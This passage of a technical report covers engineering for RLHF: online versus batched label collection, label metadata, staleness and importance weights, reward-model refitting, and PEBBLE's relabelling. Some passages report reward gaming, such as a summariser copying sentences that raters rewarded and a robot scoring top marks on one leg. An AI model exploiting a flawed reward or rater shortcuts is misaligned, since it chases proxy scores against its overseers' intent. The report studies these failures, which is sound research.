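The comparison format also allows degrees of preference. Yuan and colleagues give the example of (0.75, 0.25) for a slight preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for this label is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of (1, 0), the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

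Attribute feedback lets a researcher decide what the robot should aim for after the ratings are collected, whereas a plain comparison fixes the preferred clip when the rater answers. A model learns to give each clip a strength between 0 and 1 on every attribute. The researcher then sets target strengths, and the clip closer to the target counts as preferred. Suppose clip A has a speed of 0.9 and a torso height of 0.3, while clip B has 0.6 and 0.8. If the target is (1.0, 0.5), A is preferred because it lies 0.22 away and B lies 0.50 away. Changing the target to (0.5, 1.0) makes B the preferred clip, since it is now 0.22 away and A is 0.81 away.

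Most of the experiments in *Uni-RLHF* are offline, with about 100 crowdworkers labelling stored behaviour, but the platform also has an online mode in which people label while the policy trains. Many earlier systems alternate between labelling and training. Uni-RLHF keeps clips that await a label in a *feedback buffer*, separate from the replay buffer. The sampler copies pairs of clips from the replay buffer into the feedback buffer, and raters label them in a web browser. When enough new labels have arrived, the platform refits the reward model and recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer. Because training continues during labelling, the policy keeps changing while a pair waits for its label.

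### The front-flip demonstration

Yuan and colleagues tested the online mode by teaching Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, to do several front flips in a row. They chose this task because a suitable reward function is hard to write. For the first 20,000 time steps, the robot received a reward for exploring, so that the first clips would show varied behaviour. The platform then drew 20 pairs at random from the replay buffer every 10,000 steps and queued them for labelling. Every 50 new labels triggered a refit. Annotators answered 200 queries in total, and Yuan and colleagues report that the robot learned to do continuous front flips fluently.

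These numbers imply ten draws (200 / 20) and four refits (200 / 50). The first refit needed 50 labels, but two draws supply only 40 queries, so it had to wait for at least the third draw. Likewise, the other refits had to wait for at least the fifth, eighth and tenth draws. The last refit therefore came too late to influence any query, so at most 150 of the 200 labels could affect what people judged later. This is still online collection, but the labels had few chances to influence it.

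Because the draws were random, raters also saw a lot of old behaviour. If the first draw came at step 20,000, the tenth came at step 110,000. If the buffer kept everything, about 18% of the steps stored by then came from the exploration phase, and only 9% came from the latest 10,000 steps. Uni-RLHF also has a sampler that favours recent behaviour, but this demonstration did not use it.

The demonstration shows that labelling and training can run at the same time and produce a skill without a hand-written reward function. It had no control condition, so it can't show that simultaneous labelling works better than taking turns, or that online labels work better than 200 labels on the exploration phase alone. The time saved was probably small. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query, and at that rate one person could answer all 200 queries in 10 to 17 minutes. Simultaneous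 labelling saves more time when raters are slow or work only part of the day. Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries for their backflip, but with a different robot and training method, so the smaller number here doesn't show that Uni-RLHF uses labels more efficiently.

### Newer platforms and training libraries

Several projects from 2025 offer parts of such a platform. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) presents an open web framework for experiments with people and reinforcement learning agents. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a common programming interface. The paper describes data logging, connections to services that recruit participants, and a module for ranking trajectories, actions and policies. In one planned use, a person watches an agent in a maze and rewards it as it moves. The paper lists eight such uses, only some of which were planned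 for the first version, so a researcher should check the current code before relying on a particular feature.

*NiceWebRL* (2025) describes a Python library that turns environments written in JAX, a numerical computing framework, into online experiments. In all three of its case studies, people act in the environment, and two include an AI partner or assistant. The library could supply the environment interface and the screen. Someone who wanted to train a policy on comparisons would still have to make sure they had a sampler, a label store and a reward trainer.

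For language models, the closest match is *Trinity-RFT* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a training library from Alibaba. It splits training between an *explorer*, which generates outputs, and a *trainer*, which updates the policy. A buffer connects the two, and they can run on separate machines. If the reward for an output is late, the explorer saves the output marked "not ready for training" and moves on to other tasks. When the reward arrives, the library adds it to the buffer and changes the mark. The buffer can be a database that survives a restart, which is useful if labels take days to arrive.

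This mechanism would suit a rater who scores single outputs. Comparisons are harder to use because they don't give either output a reward, so the developer has to either fit a reward model first or use DPO instead. Pan and colleagues also describe customisable interfaces that let people curate the training data. They suggest that the explorer serve users by day and the trainer update the policy at night, with tests before the new version goes live. In this report's terms, that is batched collection in one-day rounds. All of this describes the code as of July 2025, when Pan and colleagues were still developing it.

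### What to record with each label

A label such as (1, 0) is enough to fit a reward model once. Diagnosing a training failure later takes more information, some of which is permanently lost unless the platform saves it at the time. The data format that Metz and colleagues published in 2023 includes timestamps and identifies the environment, training checkpoint and episode behind each clip. It has no field for the probability of an output or the probability that the sampler selected it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording the context in which people give feedback, including the user and the task. The case for the full set of fields below rests mainly on what an analyst could not recover without each one.

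The first field is the *policy version* that generated each output. It is needed to calculate staleness, the number of policy updates between generating an output and using its label. It is also needed to tell whether a clumsy landing that raters disliked is a new fault or one the robot has already unlearned. The date of the draw can't replace it, because clips from the same draw in the front-flip demonstration could come from very different stages of training.

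The platform must also record the *reward-model version* in use when it chose the query. That version had not yet trained on the label, so comparing its prediction with the rater's answer is a fair test. A later version may have trained on the label, which would make it look more accurate than it is. If the platform stores raw scores, it must also record which version produced them, since separately fitted reward models can have different zero points.

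*Output probability* is the probability the policy gave an output when generating it. A developer can use it to estimate from old labels how a new policy would do. Before training, the assistant in the Paris example recommended Notre-Dame 25% of the time and the countryside 75% of the time. Suppose raters approve of 20 of 25 Notre-Dame responses and 30 of 75 countryside responses, an approval rate of 50%. After training, the probabilities are 47.5% and 52.5%. The developer multiplies each old rating by the response's new probability divided by its old probability, which is 1.9 for Notre-Dame and 0.7 for the countryside. The estimated approval rate for the new policy is (20 × 1.9 + 30 × 0.7) / 100, or 59%.

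The developer needs the recorded probabilities of responses under the old policy. Counting could estimate them if there were only two possible responses, but real responses are almost never identical. In principle, the developer could recompute the probabilities with the old policy, but only if someone kept that version. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 1,000 updates would take 14 terabytes. Storing a four-byte probability for every token in 6,000 labelled pairs of 500-token responses takes only 24 megabytes.

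The platform must record the *sampling settings* along with the policy, because both affect how likely each response was. Language models usually have a temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even likelier when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the choice between Notre-Dame and the countryside depends on a single token, the probability of Notre-Dame falls from 25% to 10%, and that of the countryside rises from 75% to 90%. An analyst who assumed the default temperature of 1 would use 25% as the old probability instead of 10%, and give each Notre-Dame rating less than half the weight it should have. Other settings also change the probabilities, such as a rule that discards unlikely tokens or a system that generates 16 responses and returns only the best one. For a robot, the equivalent is any random noise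 that the training program adds to its actions.

The *selection probability* is the chance that the sampler selected a given pair as a query. Samplers often favour pairs the reward model is unsure about, so the labelled pairs are harder than the policy's usual output. Suppose the store holds 100 hard pairs and 900 easy ones, and the sampler selects hard pairs with probability 0.6 and easy ones with probability 0.1. Raters then label 60 hard pairs and 90 easy ones. If they disagree with the reward model on 24 of the hard pairs and 9 of the easy ones, the model's error rate on the labelled pairs is 33 in 150, or 22%.

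To estimate the reward model's error rate on the whole store, the analyst divides each error count by its selection probability. This gives 24 / 0.6 = 40 hard pairs and 9 / 0.1 = 90 easy ones, so the model is wrong on about 130 pairs in 1,000, or 13%. The analyst can't work out the two probabilities from the labels alone. If the sampler always takes the hardest pairs, the others have a selection probability of zero, and no calculation can correct for their absence. Metz and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback that a platform requests, where it is known how the behaviour was chosen, from feedback that people volunteer, where it isn't.

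The platform should record when it showed each query and when the rater answered. If a label arrives five hours after the robot produced the clips, the query may have waited in a long queue and then been answered in six seconds, or the rater may have opened it and stepped away. The two times distinguish these cases and preserve the order in which each rater saw the queries. Metz and colleagues suggest response time as a rough sign of mental effort and warn that earlier examples can affect later judgements.

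A *rater identifier*, which can be a pseudonym, shows whether 100 labels came from one person or from 100 people. Without it, the platform can't remove the labels of someone who turns out to have clicked at random, or tell whether labels changed because the raters changed or because the policy did. Anthropic's pool of raters changed while its assistant was improving. Comparing early and late labels from the people who worked in both periods would be one way to check the effect of that change.

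The *screen version* covers everything the rater saw apart from the behaviour itself, including the instructions, the available answers, the playback speed and which clip was on the left. Under Uni-RLHF's instructions for Walker, raters should prefer a robot that walks normally to one that slips or nearly falls, even if the second one gets further. If told simply to choose the robot that gets furthest, the same rater could give the opposite label to the same pair. Material shown before the query can also affect the rater's answers. In an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video significantly shifted people's preferences. If a platform changes its instructions or introductory video during training and doesn't record when, an analyst may mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in the policy.

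## Delay between an output, its label and the next update

A reward model scores a response in a fraction of a second, but a person may need several minutes to compare two. If training continues in the meantime, the label applies to output from an earlier version of the policy. The harm depends on how much the policy has changed since then, rather than on the length of the delay itself.

### Staleness and waiting time

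The policy starts as version 0, and each update increases the version number by one. If version v generates an output and the output's label is used in the update from version u to version u + 1, the label's *staleness* is u − v. A label used in the first update after its output was generated therefore has a staleness of 0. *Waiting time* is the clock time between generating an output and receiving its label. If training stops for a weekend until the labels arrive, they have a waiting time of two days and a staleness of 0. If the policy changes every ten seconds, a label that takes two minutes has a staleness of 12.

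Suppose 50 raters each take two minutes per comparison, so together they supply 1,500 labels an hour. The policy learns directly from the labels, as in online DPO, and updates after every 64 labels, or about every 2.6 minutes. When a rater finishes a pair, the platform adds a new pair to the back of the queue.

If the queue is empty, each new pair goes straight to a rater. While that rater thinks, the group produces 50 labels, enough for 50 / 64 or about 0.8 of an update. The policy therefore updates once during 78% of ratings and not at all during the rest. If 1,000 pairs are already in the queue, raters have to label those first, which adds 1,000 / 64 or about 16 updates. The average staleness is the number of unanswered pairs divided by the number of labels per update, or 1,050 / 64 = 16.4 in this case. The time a label spends waiting for its set of 64 to fill up doesn't add to staleness,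 because the policy doesn't change during that time.

The formula does not include the raters' speed. If they all worked twice as fast, the waiting time would halve, but updates would also come twice as often. Hiring more raters makes staleness slightly worse, because more pairs are in progress at once.

| | Pairs in queue | Labels per update | Waiting time | Average staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
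| Original system | 1,000 | 64 | 42 min | 16.4 |
| 50 more raters | 1,000 | 64 | 22 min | 17.2 |
| Shorter queue | 100 | 64 | 6 min | 2.3 |
| Larger batches | 1,000 | 640 | 42 min | 1.6 |

A shorter queue gives less protection against interruptions. A queue of 100 pairs keeps 50 raters busy for four minutes, while a queue of 1,000 keeps them busy for 40. If the server that generates pairs fails for ten minutes, raters with the 100-pair queue are idle for six minutes, and the platform collects 150 fewer labels.

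The platform can also let old queries expire. If it deletes queued pairs that are more than five updates old, no label will have a staleness above 6. This wastes computing time but no rater's time, as long as the platform deletes the pair before anyone sees it. If the policy generates 2,000 pairs an hour and raters answer 1,500, the platform will eventually delete 500 an hour. It should then show the newest pairs first, since the pairs at the front of the queue will always be close to expiry. Expiry can also bias the data if raters keep skipping difficult pairs, because those pairs will expire without a label.

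Larger batches reduce staleness when it is counted in updates, but the labelled pairs are still 42 minutes old. If each update moves the policy ten times as far, the pairs are as unrepresentative as before. *Stale but Stable* (2026) therefore measures staleness as the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability the old policy gave it when generating the text. For a token whose probability rose from 25% to 47.5%, this is ln 1.9, or 0.64. The measure also includes the effect of small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the policy, which a count of updates leaves out.

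### Three schedules

In a *synchronous* schedule, the policy generates 64 pairs, training stops until raters have labelled all of them, and the program then updates the policy and repeats the cycle. Staleness is always 0, but raters and hardware are often idle. Each of the 50 raters labels one pair in the first two minutes, then 14 of them label a second pair while 36 wait. If generation and updating take another minute, the cycle lasts five minutes and the platform collects 768 labels an hour, about half of what the raters could supply. The training hardware is idle for four minutes out of five. Sets of 100 pairs would raise the rate to 1,200 labels an hour. A single rater who leaves in the middle of a comparison delays the whole cycle, so the platform needs a time limit after which it gives the pair to someone else.

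In an *asynchronous* schedule, generation, labelling and training run at the same time, as in the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues and in Uni-RLHF. The raters supply all 1,500 labels an hour. The drawbacks are the staleness calculated above and very little time to check labels, since a bad label can reach the policy within three minutes.

In a *batched* schedule, raters might label 6,000 pairs from one version of the policy, which takes them four hours. Staff then check the labels, and training runs on the finished set. If the policy learns directly from the labels in groups of 64, this takes 94 updates. Staleness rises from 0 at the first update to 93 at the last and averages 46.5, nearly three times the average for the 1,000-pair queue. Batching therefore increases staleness, but it gives staff time to find bad labels before training uses them. It also wastes some labels,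 because the last thousand may show a flaw that was already obvious from the first hundred. The main risk is that the policy goes wrong during those 94 updates and no rater sees it until the next round.

### The online system of Ziegler and colleagues

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues built a system that was mostly asynchronous but could stop to wait for labels. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Each run used N = 2 million sampled responses. Before response number n, the system required

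l(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀)(1 − (1 − n/N)²)

labels, where L₀ is the number collected before policy training and L is the total. Halfway through the run, 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the later labels had to be in. If the raters had fallen behind, training paused. The system also kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for them at all times. At 19 points during training, it refitted the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far.

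The largest runs used 60,000 labels and about 3,900 batches of 512 responses, or roughly 15 labels per batch. The 1,000 outstanding queries therefore correspond to about 65 batches of policy training on average. The policy learned from fresh responses scored by the reward model, so the delay only affected how up to date the reward model was.

Ziegler and colleagues found that online collection made no difference to the style tasks. When the online and offline policies were each trained with 5,000 labels, raters preferred the offline policy's cheerful continuations 50% of the time and its descriptive ones 48%. In summarisation, with 60,000 labels for each policy, raters preferred the online policy for 65% of the news articles. For Reddit posts, the paper's results table gives 64% and its introduction 71%. The offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. The team concluded that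 summarisation needed online collection, and suggested that the style tasks didn't need it because they take so few labels to learn.

Chance differences between training runs may explain much of the online policy's lead in summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labels was expensive. In the same table, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although doubling the labels should not make a policy worse.

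The drawbacks of online training were clearer. Data collection, reward model training and policy training formed one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. The team often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switch back. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had to rework its quality checks to return labels quickly. By the time it identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels.

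Scale AI tested raters by adding comparisons on which trusted raters had agreed to the ordinary queries. These comparisons used samples from the original language model, so they looked ordinary at first, but raters could tell them apart as the policy changed. The checks also did not reveal a larger problem, which was that the policy had learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and they partly blame online collection for their own failure to notice.

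In one run, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought low scores while staying close to natural language. In terms of the earlier formula, it moved towards π₀ exp(−r/β) instead of π₀ exp(r/β). Raters were told to mark sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The run took place overnight while the researchers were asleep, and they found out only when training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's assembly workers can pull. A reversed sign would ruin an offline run too, but raters could help stop it early only if the system showed them current outputs.

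Ziegler and colleagues planned to use batched collection in future, with the reward model frozen while each policy trains. A team can then test each part separately, and raters no longer have to keep pace with training. They based this plan on experience and did not run a batched version for comparison, but they cite an earlier dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation.

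### Collection rounds at AI companies

Anthropic's weekly rounds followed this pattern, as did Meta's for Llama 2. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Raters wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Before each new round of policy training, the team gathered labels on the latest version's responses to keep the reward model accurate. The team trained five successive versions this way.

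Up to the third version, each policy trained on the highest-scoring responses from the version before it, which caused some forgetting. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then added the best responses from all earlier versions and report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures.

Less is public about current practice. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown and that the need for labels on a model's own outputs is poorly documented. Developers call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the current family of models, a much looser definition than the one used in reinforcement learning.

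*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative responses, refitted the reward model, trained a new policy and tested it on a random group of users for seven days. The test alone took as long as a whole Llama 2 labelling round. The paper reports on four label batches, which date from September to December 2024 and are 25 to 41 days apart. The code editor Cursor, by contrast, has used a cycle of about five hours for feedback from its users.

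Prompts can also become stale. In a chat, the prompt includes the conversation so far, and an older model may have written part of it. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the first policy scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on a measure of how many users engaged at all. Both policies generated fresh responses during training, so the gains came from newer prompts. The experiment did not test whether newer human labels would help.

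### Training on old outputs

Language model developers have another reason to accept staleness, even when no people are involved. Generating text and updating a model work best with different software, and in a synchronous schedule the hardware for one often sits idle while the other runs. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how much staleness a policy can tolerate. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A fixed reward model scored the summaries, and a larger model stood in for human judgement. The policy generated N batches of responses at once and then trained on them one by one, so staleness ranged from 0 to N − 1.

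Performance was similar at N = 1 and N = 2 but fell as N increased to 64. With PPO, old outputs mainly slowed progress. Policies at every N followed the same trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but those with larger N did not get as far along it. Online DPO tolerated old outputs best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Larger policies were also more robust to old outputs, but using a larger reward model did not improve robustness.

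These results give a rough idea of how the 1,000-pair queue would affect training, since the average staleness at N = 32 is 15.5, close to the queue's 16.4. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy ended far from the best results at N = 32, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to them even at N = 64. If the updates are of similar size, the queue could hurt a small model badly and a larger one very little.

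Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system with a staleness of 1, in which one processor generates the next batch while others train on the last. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way took 38% less time than one trained synchronously, and GPT-4o preferred each to human-written answers 57.2% of the time. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes, against 52.2% after 218 minutes for the synchronous version. For cases where labelling is slow, as it is with human raters, they tested training two or three times on each batch. This improved the smaller policies for a given number of outputs, but it also moved them further from the starting model.

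Systems with more delay usually correct for it by weighting each output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as in the earlier estimate of the approval rate for the Paris responses. These *importance weights* become extreme for long responses. If each of 500 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the response becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰ = 145 times as likely. In a batch where the other 63 responses have a weight of 1, this response gets 70% of the total weight. The *effective sample size*, usually computed as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 64 to about 2. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method shrinks the update when the effective sample size falls, and they report stable training at 128 steps off-policy.

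Many systems *clip* the weights instead. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size in the example returns to 63. But a response that the current policy gives 145 times as often as the policy that generated it now counts only twice as much, so the update no longer reflects the current policy's behaviour. Clipping therefore reduces noise but adds bias. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this trade-off and shows that, once clipping has limited the noise, the harm from longer delays comes from bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) surveys several variants, including one that clips the average ratio per token, which would be 1.01 in the example, and another that ignores outlying tokens until the batch's weights are stable enough. *Stale but Stable* tightens the clipping only for the stalest tokens, and only against changes that would move the policy further from the one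 that generated them.

A system can also refuse outputs that are too old. *DORA* (2026) sets the limit at three updates. In its training logs, responses one update old were correct as often as fresh ones on problems of equal difficulty. Overall, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, against 55.6% of those one update old. This is because harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy changes. A strict age limit would therefore remove long answers to hard problems. The same could happen with human raters, who need more time for long responses. The comparison does not test the effect of training on older responses.

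*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes a more flexible rule that rejects the stalest outputs first, with the number rejected depending on how full the store of waiting outputs is. Most of this newer evidence comes from mathematics and reasoning problems that are scored automatically. No one has yet shown that these methods work equally well when the delay comes from waiting for human raters.

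### Old outputs with valid labels

If raters in March preferred a response about Notre-Dame to one about the countryside, that judgement can still be correct in June, even if the policy no longer gives either answer. The old outputs may reveal little about the current policy's mistakes. Importance weights matter when the policy learns directly from these outputs, but a reward model doesn't need them to learn from the labels, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains scores but no policy probabilities. A platform should therefore let unanswered queries expire but keep the labels it has already paid for.

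Nie and colleagues' reward models show the difference. Each row of this table is a model trained on all labels up to a given date, and each column gives its accuracy on one batch of comparisons from recorded conversations:

| Trained on labels up to | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
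| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did little better than chance on comparisons collected 25 days later. Adding three more batches did not make the model worse at predicting the September labels. It probably would have if the new labels had contradicted the old ones. The old labels were still valid but did not cover the new comparisons. Changes in the policy may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, since the product and its users' conversations changed too. The September model's accuracy also fell once and then stayed about the same, whereas steady drift in the policy might have lowered it further with each batch.

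Nie and colleagues attribute the agreement between batches to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. If the instructions change, old labels may reflect criteria that the developer no longer uses. Labels can also become outdated when facts change. If an annotator chose a response because it named the current prime minister, that label may be wrong the day after an election, even if the policy has not been updated.

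## Keeping the reward model valid as the policy changes

Meta's September labels stayed useful for months, but the reward model fitted to them did little better than chance on October's comparisons. Online and batched systems therefore refit the reward model as new labels arrive. Each refit changes the scores that the policy is trained to raise, so the policy's behaviour changes, and the next refit has to cover the new behaviour too.

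### A target that moves in two ways

Suppose raters like 300-word answers best. If x is the length in hundreds of words, the true score is −(x − 3)². The reward model can only fit a straight line, a × x. The policy starts with answers of 100 and 200 words, which have true scores of −4 and −1. The longer answer scores 3 points higher, so training on enough labels for such pairs gives a = 3.

The policy learns that longer is better and moves on to answers of 400 and 500 words, where the shorter answer leads by 3 points. Refitting to the new labels alone gives a = −3, so the policy returns to short answers and the cycle repeats. Refitting to equal numbers of old and new labels gives a = 0, and the policy learns nothing about length. Collecting more labels of either kind doesn't help. A reward model that could represent a curve would fit all the labels and find the best length.

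If a reward model can't match people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs usually differs from the one that best fits the current policy's outputs, even with unlimited labels (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Repeated refitting could still converge. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) borrow the term *performatively stable* for a reward model that stays the same when a developer trains a policy against it and refits it to that policy's outputs. In the example, a = 3 leads to a = −3 and vice versa, so neither is stable. The known guarantee of convergence requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that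 reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. With β = 0.1, for instance, raising one response's score by 0.3 multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20.

### What to carry over at each refit

When refitting the reward model, a developer has to decide which labels to use and whether to start from the existing model or from scratch. Using all the labels preserves raters' judgements of earlier behaviour, but each refit takes more compute than the last. After ten rounds of equal size, the newest round makes up 10% of the labels, so a small reward model may fit outdated comparisons better than current ones.

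Fitting the reward model only to recent labels keeps the compute for each update constant and lets the model adapt quickly, but the model may stop giving low scores to earlier bad behaviour. In the three-answer example, the corrected policy almost never gave C, the worst answer, so its next 1,000 pairs would contain almost no comparisons with C. A model fitted to those pairs alone could give C a high score again, and the policy would return to it.

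Retraining the reward model from scratch prevents early mistakes from persisting in its weights. But it takes more computing time, and random differences between training runs can change scores even where no label has changed. Continuing from the existing weights takes less computing time and changes the model more gradually, but it gives early labels more influence. If ten sessions each add 140 labels and each refit goes through all the labels once, the model trains on the first 140 labels ten times and on the last 140 once.

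If training continues on new labels alone, the reward model may forget what it learned before. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) measured this in agents that learn a series of tasks. The researchers scored how well the reward predictor separated success from failure on an old task, first just after the agent learned that task and again at the end of training. The ratio of the final score to the first was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 in three runs, so there was no measurable forgetting, though the researchers had expected some. These agents kept training on stored experience from earlier tasks. Without it, later training completely overwrote the network's internal representations. The rewards came from the tasks rather than from people, but the result suggests mixing old labels into every incremental refit.

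Ackermann and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps all the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. A pair's weight is the product of its two probability ratios, which is 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33 for the Notre-Dame and countryside responses. These weights can become extreme, so Ackermann and colleagues raise each one to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become 21,000 times as likely then gets only about 1% more weight.

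They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of raters. They trained the policy in three stages, refitting its reward model with reweighting before the second and third. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% for PPO with a fixed reward model, averaged over three runs. The weights were nearly equal, so reweighting probably explains little of this gain. At each new stage, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

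Refitting also makes PPO's *value function* out of date. This network predicts the reward a response should get, and PPO uses the prediction as a baseline for the actual reward. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reset the value function after each refit. Refitting too often can make results worse, even when labels arrive quickly. They got better results by refitting every 100,000 training samples than every 50,000 or 25,000, and suspect that frequent resets left the value function inaccurate too often.

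### PEBBLE and the relabelling of stored behaviour

When a robot learns from a replay buffer, refitting the reward model makes the reward stored with each step out of date. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) deals with this by relabelling the buffer after every refit.

1. Explore. For the first 10,000 time steps the robot ignores the task. It earns more reward the further its current state lies from similar states in the buffer, so the first clips show varied movements that raters can tell apart.
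2. Ask. On the walking and running tasks, the platform holds a feedback session every 20,000 steps. The largest budget for two of the robots allowed 140 queries per session, each with two clips of 50 steps. The platform usually picks pairs for which the predicted preference is close to 50%.
3. Fit. Three small networks continue training on all the labels so far. Each gives every time step a reward between −1 and 1.
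4. Relabel. The new reward model scores every step in the buffer, and its scores replace the stored rewards.
5. Update. An off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), draws stored steps at random. It trains a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state, and trains the policy to choose actions with high estimates. The robot meanwhile adds new steps to the buffer until the next session.

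Suppose the reward model at first gives a robot a reward of 0.8 for each step of hopping on one leg. Raters object, and the refitted model gives 0.1. Without relabelling, the replay buffer might hold 90,000 hopping steps with the old reward and 10,000 with the new one. The Q-function can't fit both, so it learns roughly their average, 0.73. PEBBLE discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the value of hopping forever is 100 times the reward per step. The Q-function would therefore value it at about 73 instead of 10, and the raters' objection would have little effect on the policy.

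Relabelling removes the contradiction without any new human labels. It also makes the steps from the exploration phase useful for learning the task, since their original rewards measured only novelty. The Q-function still needs updates before its estimates match the new rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided stale rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which discard old behaviour, but such algorithms need much more interaction with the environment.

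Lee and colleagues tested the parts of PEBBLE on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version. Relabelling alone significantly improved performance. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final policy better. On all three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with the same number of labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so these results don't account for human error.

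The researchers also labelled some clips themselves. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries. Christiano and colleagues used 900 in 2017, though this wasn't a controlled comparison. Another robot, Walker, had earned the maximum score under the standard reward function while using only one leg. With 200 human queries, it learned to use both.

### A constant that comparisons leave open

PEBBLE compares clips of equal length. If a refit adds a constant c to the reward for every step, the total for a 50-step clip rises by 50c. Both clips gain the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same and no label can reveal the change. It can still change which behaviour earns most over a whole episode if episodes differ in length:

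| Added per step | Finish in 10 steps | Loiter for 100 steps | Crash after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 6 | 10 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −5 | −100 | −2 |

Under the original rewards, finishing earns the most. Adding 0.1 per step makes loitering earn more than finishing, as does any constant above 5/90 (about 0.056). Subtracting 1 per step makes a quick crash the best option. All three reward models fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related result: a reward function can perfectly fit a complete, error-free set of fixed-length comparisons even when its best policy conflicts with the best policy under the true reward function.

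Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if all episodes are equally long. If each episode has 1,000 steps, a constant of 0.1 gives every episode 100 extra points. The constant matters when an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds or fails.

*Normalisation*, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to their language model's scores, also stops the constant from changing between refits. The program rescales the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on a set of reference steps, so an extra 0.1 per step cancels out. The set has to stay the same between refits, or the zero point moves as the policy improves.

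Comparisons of whole episodes can show where the reward's zero point should be, while normalisation only keeps it in one place. If the totals are 6 for finishing and 10 for loitering, the reward model predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or 1.8%, that a rater will prefer finishing. When the rater does prefer finishing, the loss is 4.0, so training strongly corrects the constant in the reward.

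A chat assistant usually avoids the problem because each response gets a single score, however long it is. If a refit raises the Paris scores from 2 and 1 to 12 and 11, both responses gain the same factor in the formula for the optimal policy, so with β = 1, Notre-Dame still has a probability of 47.5%. The probabilities also stay the same if the added constant differs between prompts, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* notes.

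Developers still have reasons to normalise a chat assistant's scores. If a refit doubles the scores to 4 and 2, this has the same effect as halving β, and the probability of Notre-Dame rises to 71%. A sudden shift in the scores also makes the value function's predictions inaccurate. If it still predicts a reward of 1.5, a countryside response that now scores 11 looks 9.5 points better than expected. PPO may then make the worse response more likely until the predictions adjust to the new scores.

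### Over-optimisation across rounds

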